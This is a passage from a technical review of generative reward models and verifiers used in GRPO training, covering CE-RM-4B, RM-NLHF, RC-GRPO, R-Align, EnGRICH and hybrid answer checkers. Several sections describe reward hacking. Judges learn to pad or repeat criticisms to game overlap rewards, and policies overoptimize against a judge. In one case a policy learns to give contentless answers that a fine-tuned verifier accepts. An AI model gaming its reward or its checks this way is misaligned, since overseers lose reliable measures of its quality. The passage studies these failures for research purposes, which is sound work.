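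A pairwise judge is awkward to use for rewards because GRPO needs a number for each answer. One can compare every pair of answers in the group and convert the wins into ratings, as in chess. For a group of n answers, this takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 28 for a group of 8 and 2,016 for the 64 answers that Shao and colleagues sampled in *DeepSeekMath*. If each comparison requires a page of reasoning, the judge soon uses more compute than the policy.

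Researchers therefore usually test such judges by having them label pairs of answers and then training a policy on the labels with DPO, as Hu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *CE-RM*. If all the pairs exist before training starts, the judge never labels answers from the updated policy. Such a test uses the judge to improve a dataset, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a policy optimizes against the judge over many steps.

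### CE-RM-4B and its shared criteria

Hu and colleagues argue that generative reward models do well on benchmarks but disappoint in reinforcement learning, and they blame pairwise judging and poorly chosen criteria. A pointwise judge avoids the quadratic number of comparisons, but it may invent criteria separately for each answer. It might grade the correct answer about the Moon on accuracy and clarity. For the wrong answer, which reads well, it might choose clarity and interest, so the error about rotation would not lower that answer's grade. GRPO would then subtract one grade from the other even though they measure different things.

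Their remedy is to write the criteria from the prompt alone and then apply the same list to every answer. They first tried this without any training, by prompting the model Qwen3-Max in three ways:

| How the judge works | RewardBench (2 answers per prompt) | RewardBench 2 (4 answers) | RM-Bench (6 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses the answer, then grades it | 90.0% | 76.7% | 79.8% |
| Writes criteria for each answer | 90.3% | 78.8% | 81.5% |
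| Writes one set of criteria for all answers | 90.6% | 79.8% | 83.0% |

The advantage of shared criteria over separate ones grows from 0.3 to 1.0 to 1.5 points as the number of answers rises. This is what one would expect if separate criteria add noise to each comparison, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty, which may explain part of the increase.

CE-RM-4B is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to work this way, grading from 0 to 10 in half points. Hu and colleagues began with 80,000 public preference pairs and kept those that the untrained 4B model judged correctly at most 60% of the time. After balancing the types of task, they kept only the pairs that Qwen3-Max could judge correctly under at least one set of criteria, which left about 5,700. They first trained the 4B model to imitate about 2,200 examples written by Qwen3-Max, then trained it with GRPO.

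In the GRPO stage, the model writes four sets of criteria for each prompt and grades both answers twice under each set. Suppose that under one set the better answer receives 8 and 6, and the worse one 5 and 7. The better answer scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons (8 against 5, 8 against 7, and 6 against 5), so this set of criteria receives a reward of 0.75. The evaluation that gave the better answer 8 receives a reward of 1 because 8 is higher than both of the worse answer's scores, while the one that gave it 6 receives 0.5 because 6 is higher than only one of them. Hu and colleagues thus get separate rewards for criteria and evaluations from ordinary preference labels, though even the criteria are still trained with outcome supervision.

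Training made the grades more consistent, which may matter more for a policy than accuracy does. When the untrained model graded the same answer four times, the variance of its grades was 1.42 under different sets of criteria (a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the ten-point scale) and 0.62 under a single set. For CE-RM-4B, the variances were 0.44 and 0.18. GRPO's rescaling magnifies small differences, so four equally good answers with noisy grades of 7, 7.5, 7.5 and 8 get the same advantages as the scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6 in the earlier example. The policy would then learn as much from noise as from real differences in quality.

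CE-RM-4B is accurate for its size but does not beat larger models on every benchmark, so the case for using it depends on how well the policies it trains perform. It scores 89.0% on RewardBench, below the 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 (91.4%) and the Reward Reasoning Model (91.2%). It beats both on PPE Correctness, with 69.7% against 59.3% and 67.9%.

### Policies trained with CE-RM-4B

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which already follows instructions, with GRPO for 250 steps on prompts drawn from 50,000 queries in the Tulu 3 dataset. They compared CE-RM-4B with CompassJudger1-32B, a pointwise judge eight times as large, and with a 4B model that they trained similarly but that writes its criteria after seeing each answer. The evaluation again used Arena-Hard, where strong language models act as judges. It covered the first version and two categories of the second, with Arena-Hard's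 correction for style.

| Training judge | Group size | Arena-Hard | Version 2, hard prompts | Version 2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B as it was) | – | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger1-32B | 4 | 75.0 | 13.4 | 27.1 |
| 4B, separate criteria | 4 | 71.0 | 12.9 | 37.6 |
| CE-RM-4B | 4 | 75.7 | 16.3 | 42.9 |
| CE-RM-4B, average of four gradings | 4 | 78.3 | 17.6 | 48.0 |
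| CompassJudger1-32B | 8 | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| 4B, separate criteria | 8 | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM-4B | 8 | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

All the judges improved the policy. The two 4B judges give the cleanest comparison because they differ mainly in where their criteria come from, and the policy trained with shared criteria was better in all six cases. Most of these differences are larger than the evaluation's uncertainty, which is about ±2 points for the first version of Arena-Hard. This uncertainty comes from scoring a finished policy and doesn't include variation between training runs. With that reservation, the results are good evidence that how a judge writes its critique affects the policy.

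The comparison with CompassJudger is harder to interpret. Its accuracy averaged 56.5% across five benchmarks, against 77.4% for CE-RM-4B. Yet with groups of four, the policies trained on the two judges scored almost the same on the first version of Arena-Hard (75.0 and 75.7), while their creative writing scores were far apart. The judges' benchmark accuracy therefore can't be used to predict which sets of prompts will show a large difference between the policies.

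Averaging four gradings raised the policy's score on all three measures. Ankner and colleagues had found no such benefit from averaging the scores of several critiques for best-of-N selection on Arena-Hard, but their model outputs a continuous number. CE-RM-4B grades in half points and often produces ties, which give GRPO no training signal. Averaging breaks these ties and also reduces noise. Reducing noise matters more when a policy trains on every grade than when a judge only picks the best response.

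On creative writing, the policy's score rose from 14.4 to 49.1, about twice the 24.7 of the larger Qwen3-14B without such training. On hard prompts, it finished only slightly above that model, at 18.2 against 17.1. The creative writing improvement may be real, but this is also the task that gives judges the least to check, and a policy trained on one language model's preferences could score well with another model that shares them. CE-RM-4B first learned to grade by imitating Qwen3-Max, and no people rated the stories.

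Hu and colleagues did not train a policy with a scalar reward model or a verdict-only one. Their results can therefore show that one way of writing a critique worked better than another, but not that writing a critique helped. They could easily have added a scalar model trained on the same 80,000 public pairs, or on the 5,700 that survived the filter. They mention other work that found scalar models poorly calibrated, but GRPO's rescaling should make this less harmful here. They also name pairwise judging as a main reason for the gap between benchmarks and training, but did not train a policy with a pairwise judge. Their argument about the compute it requires is sound, but they did not test whether pairwise rewards also produce worse policies.

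The Arena-Hard scores of the policy trained with CE-RM-4B and groups of eight improved steadily along with the judge's grades, showing no sign of overoptimization within 250 steps. The paper includes no such curve for the other judges, and 250 steps may be too few for a decline to begin, so it remains unclear whether shared criteria postpone it.

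## Human critiques as the training target: four methods and their policies

Hu and colleagues trained CE-RM-4B by rewarding criteria and evaluations that led to the right verdict, but they didn't check whether its critiques gave the reasons people had for their choices. Four methods published in 2026 add this check to the training of pairwise judges, and all four papers use the resulting judges to train policies. The most recent paper also retrains two of the other methods under its own conditions, which tests whether their results hold in a new setup.

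### Right verdicts with wrong critiques

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two AI judges chose the same answer for different reasons. A user had asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. A human expert preferred answer B because answer A broke the limit and never named the game. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but because it used emoji, labelled its options clearly and carried the heading "Under 100 Characters". The stronger o3 chose B after checking the length and the name, and it found three of the expert's four points. An accuracy benchmark would mark both judges correct, but they could have very different effects in training. A policy that o3-mini rewards for saying its text is short may learn to say so and ignore the limit.

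To find out how common such verdicts are, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explain their preferences in writing. They counted a judge's critique as flawed if it did not share enough of the core arguments in the human one. The quantity they report is

P(flawed critique | right verdict)

which is a share of the correct verdicts only. It was 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. Gemini was right on about 82% of HelpSteer3 pairs, so it was right with a sound critique on about 61% of them. For the RM-R1 judge, which was right on 65%, the figure falls to 36%. On mathematics problems the same models almost never reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning.

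These rates depend heavily on the reference and the grader. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same thing on HelpSteer3 with its own procedure and got 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, less than half the other figure. A strict comparison also counts a judge as flawed when it finds a valid reason the human didn't mention. Differences between judges within one study are therefore more informative than any single rate.

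### RM-NLHF: a bonus for the human's arguments

Two language models judged critiques more accurately when they had a human critique for comparison. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested them on 49 critiques, each labelled correct or incorrect by hand. GPT-5 mini agreed with 24 of the labels when it judged the critiques directly, and with 42 when it compared each critique's core arguments with those of the human critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 36 to 45. The sample is tiny, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that the human critiques contain something the graders miss on their own.

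Their method, RM-NLHF, turns this comparison into a reward for the judge:

R = 0 if the verdict is wrong

R = 1 + λ · R_process if the verdict is right

GPT-5 mini lists the core arguments in both critiques and computes F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's arguments that match one of the human's) and recall (the share of the human's arguments that the judge found). R_process is 1 if F1 exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. Output in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

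In the earlier example, the human critique might have one core argument, that B is wrong about the Moon's rotation. A judge that makes this argument and also praises A's clarity has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so it gets the bonus. If it adds a third argument that isn't in the human critique, F1 drops to exactly 0.5 and it loses the bonus. A judge that says only "A is shorter" still gets 1 for the right verdict, but no bonus.

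The bonus also helps when outcome rewards tie. If all eight sampled judgments of an easy pair reach the right verdict, they receive the same outcome reward and GRPO gets no training signal. The bonus provides one by giving a higher reward to the judgments that found the real flaw.

Overlap with a human critique is a proxy, and the judges learned to exploit it. When an early version rewarded recall alone, the judge wrote far too many criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its accuracy on benchmarks. With F1 as the reward, the judge began repeating one criticism during long training runs, so the team instructed GPT-5 mini to check for repetition before scoring.

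Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs came with human critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested ways to handle this mixture in a smaller trial on HelpSteer3 alone, where they withheld the human critiques for a random half of the pairs. Giving the bonus only on the half with critiques, and using outcome supervision alone on the other half, worked worse than using outcome supervision alone on all pairs, probably because the same behaviour then earned different rewards in the two halves. They therefore trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two answers and the judge's critique. For pairs without a human critique, they used MetaRM's prediction to set the bonus. They kept updating MetaRM while training the judge, because a frozen version became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed.

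Removing the critique bonus lowered the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports an average of 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, but the seven scores with the bonus average 63.4%, so critique supervision added 1.9 points rather than 3.2.

### From pairwise verdicts to rewards, and the first policy test

To turn pairwise verdicts into rewards for GRPO, Wang, Wang and colleagues use a double-elimination tournament, in which the policy's answers to a prompt meet in pairs and drop out after a second loss. Eight answers need 14 or 15 comparisons this way, instead of 28. Li and colleagues, who adopted the procedure, convert the final ranks into rewards:

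r = 1 − (rank − 1)/(K − 1)

where K is the number of answers. For eight answers the rewards run from 1 for the winner down to 0 in equal steps of 1/7.

Equally spaced rewards don't reflect how much better one answer is than the next. After GRPO's rescaling, the top-ranked of the eight answers in every group has an advantage of 1.53 and the bottom-ranked has −1.53, however much the answers differ. A judge's arbitrary choices between near-equal answers therefore change the policy as much as its well-founded ones. This noise affects every judge in these comparisons, so it shouldn't favour any of them, but it could hide a real difference between them.

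Wang, Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on HelpSteer3 prompts for 100 GRPO steps, once with the RM-NLHF judge and once with a judge trained with only outcome supervision. Four language models compared the two policies' answers on Arena-Hard v2.

| Evaluator | RM-NLHF policy wins | Outcome-only policy wins | Ties | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.70% | 34.40% | 7.90% | 23.3 |
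| GPT-5.1 | 54.96% | 37.67% | 7.37% | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 49.47% | 43.98% | 6.55% | 5.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.19% | 41.58% | 11.23% | 5.6 |
| Average | 52.33% | 39.41% | 8.26% | 12.9 |

All four evaluators prefer the policy trained with critique supervision, but the largest margin is four times the smallest. The benchmark has 500 hard prompts, which gives a margin of 5.5 points a standard error of about 4, so either of the two smaller margins, taken alone, could be due to chance. The four results also aren't independent, because every evaluator read answers from the same two policies.

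Language models tend to favour longer answers, but the RM-NLHF policy wrote shorter ones than the other policy, so length does not explain the preference. A more serious problem is that the comparison leaves out the starting policy. The result shows that one trained policy was better than the other, but not whether training improved either. Both may have improved, or the outcome-supervised judge may have made its policy worse.

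### Best-of-N selection with the same judges

To test the same two judges without policy training, each judge picked the best of N answers from the untrained DeepSeek model, again through a tournament. MATH-500 measures correct answers and HumanEval+ measures working code, so the scoring doesn't depend on a language model's preferences.

| Selection | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
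| None | 62.92% | 77.13% | 3.39% |
| Best of 2, outcome-only | 63.65% | 76.30% | 3.69% |
| Best of 2, RM-NLHF | 64.90% | 76.95% | 3.56% |
| Best of 4, outcome-only | 65.45% | 75.77% | 3.93% |
| Best of 4, RM-NLHF | 66.80% | 81.04% | 3.85% |
| Best of 8, outcome-only | 65.99% | 75.00% | 4.30% |
| Best of 8, RM-NLHF | 67.60% | 85.98% | 4.64% |

On HumanEval+, a set of 164 coding problems, the share of programs that passed with the outcome-supervised judge fell from 76.30% to 75.00% as N grew from 2 to 8. It was always below the 77.13% that the model achieved without selection. With the RM-NLHF judge, the share rose from 76.95% to 85.98%. The fall amounts to only about two problems and could be noise, but the gap between the judges at N = 8 is 18 problems, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

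A plausible reason is that style is a poor guide to whether a program runs. A judge that has learned to reward clear comments and tidy layout can do reasonably well on preference pairs but gain nothing from having more programs to choose from. Consistent with this, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that the RM-NLHF judge used "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, while the outcome-supervised judge used "comprehensive" and "clear" more often.

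On the other two benchmarks the advantage at N = 8 is small, at 1.6 points for mathematics and 0.3 for Arena-Hard.

### RC-GRPO and R-Align: no reward for the verdict alone

Under RM-NLHF, a lucky guess still earns most of the reward. The other two methods published early in 2026 remove that. The method of Wang, Liu and colleagues, which Li and colleagues call RC-GRPO, multiplies the two parts:

R = R_rationale × R_outcome

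R_outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so a right verdict with no matching reason earns nothing.

To compute R_rationale, GPT-5 first splits each human critique into separate, concrete reasons and drops vague ones. The judge must list its own reasons in order of importance, and a language model matches the two lists one to one, so that a single broad remark can't count as several matches. The reward is the average precision of the judge's list, a measure from information retrieval. Each matching reason contributes the fraction of the judge's reasons, up to and including that one, that have a match. The reward is the sum of these fractions divided by the number of human reasons. If the human gave four reasons and only the judge's first and third reasons match, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If only the third and fourth match, it is (1/3 + 2/4)/4 = 0.21.

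The formula encourages the judge to put the decisive reason first. But it doesn't penalize unmatched reasons at the end of the list, and the training doesn't limit the list's length, so adding more reasons at the end can only help the judge's score. A similar loophole spoiled the recall version of RM-NLHF.

Wang, Liu and colleagues treat the share of human reasons that a judge recovers as a separate metric, which they call rationale consistency. The best of 19 frontier models scored only about 40%. Training a judge on outcomes alone lowered its rationale consistency, while rewarding both outcomes and rationale consistency raised it from 25% to 37%. The combined reward also improved accuracy over outcome supervision, by 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench. They report that policies trained with their judge did better on Arena-Hard v2, including a 7% gain in creative writing.

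R-Align, by Lai and colleagues, is equally strict. It gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and a second model accepts the critique, and 0 otherwise. The second model picks out the decisive factors in a reference critique, such as a factual error, and rejects any critique that misses them. But people wrote only some of the material behind these references. For each HelpSteer3 pair, Gemini 3 Pro merged several human reviews into one reference. For pairs that had only a label, it wrote an explanation of the label, which may be plausible without being the reason for anyone's choice.

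The table compares judges by accuracy and by the share of their right verdicts that had a rejected critique.

| Judge | HelpSteer3: accuracy | HelpSteer3: rejected critiques | RewardBench 2: accuracy | RewardBench 2: rejected critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained as a judge | 74.1% | 40.0% | 87.9% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome supervision | 75.5% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 92.0% | 14.6% |
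| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 88.5% | 36.7% |

Outcome supervision made the 14-billion-parameter judge slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse, as one would expect if training reinforces lucky guesses. But with an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of rejected critiques on HelpSteer3 hardly changed (45.8% before and 44.6% after), so this side effect does not always occur. R-Align reduced the share of rejected critiques at both sizes.

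The first and last rows come from an experiment in which Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B twice, once with the untrained Qwen3-14B as judge and once with the Reward Reasoning Model. The two judges were almost equally accurate, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The researchers tested both policies at intervals on general questions, science and mathematics, coding and instruction following. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the average score of the one trained with the Reward Reasoning Model collapsed.

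This is a clear case of overoptimization that benchmark accuracy did not predict. Lai and colleagues attribute it to the difference in unsound critiques, and the direction of that difference is consistent with their explanation. But the judges also differ in size, base model and training history, any of which could make one easier to exploit. Comparing the second and third rows of the table would be cleaner, because those judges share a base model. Lai and colleagues report consistent gains in all four areas for policies trained with R-Align judges.

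### EnGRICH: rubrics and guided revision

The methods described so far reduce a human critique to a number. EnGRICH, by Li and colleagues, keeps more of its content. As described earlier, it trains a helper model to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second helper, the verifier, then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m matched points, u missing and e incorrect ones, the score is

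Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

For the Moon question, a rubric might contain these points:

1. A correctly explains that the Moon turns once per orbit.
2. B wrongly claims that the Moon does not rotate.
3. B's claim would not explain the observation, since a Moon that did not rotate would show us all its sides over an orbit.
4. B is right that nobody had seen the far side before the space age.

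Suppose the judge's critique covers the first two points, leaves out the third, and calls B's remark about the space age false. Then m = 2, u = 1 and e = 1, and the score is 4/7, or 0.57. If the critique had not mentioned the space age, the score would have been 4/6, or 0.67, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does. The judge's reward for a right verdict is 1 + λ times the score. With Li and colleagues' λ of 0.5, the reward is 1.29 for the critique with the false statement, 1.33 for the one with the omission, and 1.5 for a complete one.

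EnGRICH also uses the rubric when all eight sampled verdicts on a pair are wrong and earn zero reward. It gives the judge one of its own critiques, the rubric and the verifier's marks, but not the right verdict, and the judge writes a new assessment. If the new verdict is right, the new assessment replaces the old one in the group. EnGRICH subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so a new assessment with a reward of 1.29 has an advantage of 1.13, and the other seven have −0.16 each. The judge then learns to produce the revised assessment from the prompt and answers alone.

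This step can reintroduce guessing. There are only two possible verdicts, so changing a wrong verdict always produces the right one, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that an accepted revision need not rest on better evidence.

In Li and colleagues' ablations on the Gemma 3 12B model, the full method averaged 70.3% accuracy over seven benchmarks, against 67.4% for outcome supervision. The average was also 67.4% when they restricted the rubric's reward and the guided revision to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, and 66.7% when they stopped training the rubric writer after its initial training on human critiques. The advantage thus depended on extending the rubrics to the other 48,000 pairs, which had only preference labels, and on continuing to train the rubric writer on them. Wang, Wang and colleagues also had trouble when they rewarded critiques on only part of their data. Accuracy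 did rise, however, as Li and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping the preference pairs the same.

Judges with better critiques did not always give more accurate verdicts. The judge with the frozen rubric writer gave flawed critiques for 23.0% of its correct verdicts. A version trained with guided revision but without the Keypoint-F1 bonus did so for 25.8%, yet its average accuracy was 1.5 points higher. Li and colleagues did not train policies with these variants, so it is unknown whether a policy benefits from better critiques or from more accurate verdicts.

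### EnGRICH's policies and a second test of RM-NLHF

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for 100 GRPO steps on HelpSteer3 prompts, using tournaments among eight answers. They did this with four Gemma 3 12B judges, including their own versions of RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, such as a word limit. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare answers and corrects the result for their length.

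| Training judge | Judge's accuracy, seven benchmarks | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | – | 84.84 | 39.63 | 15.24 |
| Outcome supervision | 67.44 | 83.73 | 40.54 | 19.19 |
| RC-GRPO | 66.60 | 83.55 | 40.21 | 18.87 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.21 | 84.10 | 40.43 | 19.74 |
| EnGRICH | 70.32 | 87.06 | 42.80 | 21.43 |

The policy trained with EnGRICH was best on all three benchmarks. IFEval is the most convincing because the result doesn't depend on a language model's preferences. The policies trained with the other three judges did slightly worse on it than the initial policy. Of its 541 prompts, the EnGRICH policy satisfied 12 more than the initial policy and 18 more than the one trained with outcome supervision. The standard error of each score is about 1.5 points, so the lead over outcome supervision is probably real for these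 two policies, though another training run might give a different lead.

Every judge improved creative writing, but the choice of judge mattered less than using one at all. Outcome supervision raised the score by 4.0 points, and EnGRICH added another 2.2.

RM-NLHF clearly beat outcome supervision in the paper that introduced it, but the two barely differ here. RM-NLHF leads by 0.37 points on IFEval (two prompts) and 0.55 on creative writing, and trails by 0.11 on AlpacaEval 2. RC-GRPO is slightly behind outcome supervision on all three, which is a respectable result given that its judge trained on a fifth of the data. RC-GRPO needs a human critique for every pair, so its judge had only 12,000 pairs, while the others had 60,000.

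The two tests of RM-NLHF used the same kind of prompts and the same number of policy steps, but differed in most other respects:

| | Wang, Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model of the judge | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length | Gemma 3 12B, with only small added adapters in training |
| Preference pairs | 164,062 | 60,000 |
| Pairs with human critiques | 36,255 | 12,000 |
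| Judge training | 1,200 steps of 256 pairs | 934 steps of 64 pairs |
| Judge's accuracy compared with outcome supervision | +1.9 points | −0.2 points |
| Policy | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 |
| Evaluation | The two policies directly against each other, with four evaluators | Each policy scored separately on three benchmarks |

The accuracy row suggests that the difference arose before any policy training. When Li and colleagues trained a judge on critiques with the RM-NLHF recipe, it was no more accurate, so one would not expect a much better policy. Their RM-NLHF judge was trained on a third as many human critiques and about a fifth as many pairs in total. They may also have tuned their own method more carefully than a competitor's.

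The form of the evaluation probably explains part of it too. Comparing two policies directly can reveal a small, consistent advantage that disappears when each is compared with a much stronger model. The DeepSeek model scored only 3.39% on Arena-Hard v2 before training, so a difference between two versions of it would have been hard to see in scores against the benchmark's reference answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues could have settled this by publishing separate scores for their two policies, and Li and colleagues could have done so by comparing theirs directly.

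The second test is a reason to doubt that the 12.9-point margin would hold for other models. EnGRICH has not yet been tested in the same way, and its only policy results come from its inventors, as the first results for RM-NLHF did. Those results also can't establish that sounder critiques produced the better policy, because the EnGRICH judge was 2.9 points more accurate than the one with outcome supervision. That accuracy might have improved the policy whatever reasons the judge gave.

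### Seeds, scalar judges and training curves

Neither Wang, Wang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues repeated a policy run with a different random seed, so variation between training runs is again unmeasured. This matters for the 12.9-point margin and for EnGRICH's lead, but hardly for RM-NLHF's two-prompt lead on IFEval, which is too small to support a conclusion anyway.

Both teams also left out a comparison with a policy trained using a scalar reward model. This omission is notable for RM-NLHF because its paper's accuracy table includes scalar models. One of them, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward, averaged 68.7% on the seven benchmarks, 5 points above the 7-billion-parameter RM-NLHF judge that trained the policy. Skywork-Reward has a different base model and training data, so it would have been an imperfect control. But it scores each answer directly, without a tournament, and a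 developer choosing a judge of that size would want to know which of the two trains the better policy.

Finally, both teams evaluated their policies only at the end of training. Wang, Wang and colleagues tracked the length of the answers over the 100 steps, but not their quality. The training rewards can't show whether quality changed, because the rank formula above keeps the average reward in every group at 0.5, however good or bad the answers become. The rising score that usually accompanies overoptimization therefore cannot appear. Detecting a decline would require tests at intervals, like those that revealed the collapse under the Reward Reasoning Model. The tests would also have to continue well beyond 100 steps, since overoptimization can appear late in longer runs with reasoning judges.

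## Mathematics and factual questions: reward models that check an answer

Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can measure directly whether a policy has improved. Overoptimization appears as a growing gap between the share of answers the reward model accepts and the share that are correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues used such problems only for best-of-N selection with the RM-NLHF judge, whereas the experiments below used them to train policies.

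### Checking against an answer key

A reward model that compares a policy's final answer with the known one is usually called a verifier. It can err by rejecting a right answer or accepting a wrong one. Its recall is the share of right answers that it accepts, and its precision is the share of accepted answers that are right.

Accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one can carry equal weight in GRPO but lead to different behaviour. Suppose the policy writes eight wrong answers to a hard problem and the verifier accepts one. That answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. If the verifier instead rejects one of eight right answers, that answer gets −2.65. The policy can avoid wrongful rejections with a small change, by writing its answers in a form the verifier recognizes. But if it finds a wrong answer that the verifier accepts for every problem, it can earn the reward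 without solving any of them.

Many verifiers are programs with hand-written rules, and they have trouble with answers in an unexpected form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the answer key had π/4, the model answered 45°, and the rules rejected it. A language model that works through the conversion can determine that the two are equal.

*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives an often-quoted comparison of two reward models that check mathematical answers. In spot checks, a scalar reward model was reportedly right about 84.4% of the time, and one that reasoned before giving its verdict was right about 98.5% of the time. The team used the second model in training. Spot checks are informal, so both figures are best treated as rough. The comparison as usually quoted also doesn't include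 a policy trained with the scalar model, so it doesn't show whether the extra 14 points of accuracy improved the policy, or by how much.

### A more accurate verifier that the policy learned to fool

Huang and colleagues measured both static accuracy and the effect on policies. For the static test, they collected 8,000 language-model answers to problems from four datasets and used GPT-4o to label which ones matched the answer key. On a sample of 1,000, these labels agreed closely with those of two people.

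The rule-based verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they missed some right ones. The paper's introduction reports that they recognized 86% of right answers on average, which matches the figure for the simplest of the three programs tested. A more careful program from Hugging Face recognized 93% of the right answers from a strong reasoning model. That share fell to 88% on the hardest of the four datasets, and to 47% on a fifth dataset, which contained general science questions.

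To recover correct answers that the rules miss, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid in which a language model judges only the answers the rules reject. The model can therefore only add acceptances. But because the rules reject nearly all wrong answers, nearly all of them reach the model, and the rules offer no protection if the model is easy to fool.

They tried three critique-writing models of 1.5 billion parameters in this role. The first was a small version of DeepSeek-R1 without further training, and the second was the same model after they fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. The third was general-verifier, which other researchers had trained for this task. The policy was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO. In the table, precision and recall cover only the difficult answers that the rules had rejected. For the first two training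 sets, the scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. For the last, they are accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

| Verifier | Precision / recall | DeepScaleR (mathematics) | Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | – | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and untrained model | 0.68 / 0.49 | 57.3 | – | – |
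| Rules and fine-tuned model | 0.73 / 0.62 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules and general-verifier | 0.90 / 0.86 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The untrained model improved the policy by 2.3 points over rules alone but increased training time by 25.7%. Fine-tuning made the model a better verifier by the static measure, but the policy trained with it was worse. On Skywork-OR1 and the science questions, that policy did worse than one trained with rules alone.

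The scores in the table come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show how badly the runs with the fine-tuned model ended. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems. For about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the verifier's reward and GPT-4o's stayed close together. Then the verifier's reward rose sharply, GPT-4o's fell steeply, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. The policy had learned to give certain answers that the verifier accepted even though they had no mathematical content. The same divergence began at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on the science questions.

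The gain in static accuracy was smaller than it looks, which makes the collapse easier to understand. Over all answers to DeepScaleR problems, fine-tuning the model raised the hybrid's recall from 96.8% to 97.3% but lowered its precision from 98.6% to 98.3%. Neither figure measures performance on the meaningless answers that later fooled the verifier, because the test consisted of genuine attempts to solve problems. The fine-tuning data also consisted of genuine attempts, which may be why fine-tuning did not help the verifier reject meaningless answers.

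Huang and colleagues then tested the verifiers directly with 13 kinds of manipulated answers to 471 problems. Across the six kinds they highlight, the untrained model accepted an average of 18% of these answers, the fine-tuned one 22% and general-verifier 14%. The small difference between the untrained and fine-tuned models can't explain why the policy exploited only the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find the untrained model's flaws. Chance may also have played a part, since they report only one run with the untrained model. Chance doesn't explain the fine-tuned model's failure, which occurred on all three datasets. But that model also used a different prompt, which included the original question, so the fine-tuning may not be the only cause.

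### Was the reasoning itself the weakness?

The 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify, which outputs a verdict without reasoning, was much more robust and accepted only 0.4% of the same manipulated answers. In a policy run on DeepScaleR, its reward never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004. The policy's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose to 21.7 by the last steps, compared with 20.4 at the best checkpoint with the untrained model. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the two policies are about equal, but the run with xVerify clearly remained stable.

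Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer verifiers that give only a verdict. They argue that when a verifier writes out its reasoning, a manipulated answer can lead that reasoning astray and so produce a wrong verdict. They also suggest that training on a right-or-wrong decision teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features of an answer.

Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment compares verifiers that differ in more than their output. xVerify has a different base model and different training data, and either could explain its resistance. Its size probably doesn't, because a version with 0.5 billion parameters resisted equally well. Some models that reason also did well on the manipulated answers. Qwen2.5-72B, without any special training, accepted at most 1.3% of the answers of each of the six kinds. Deciding between the explanations would require a matched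 comparison, which is also missing for summarization.

### The same verifier on harder answers

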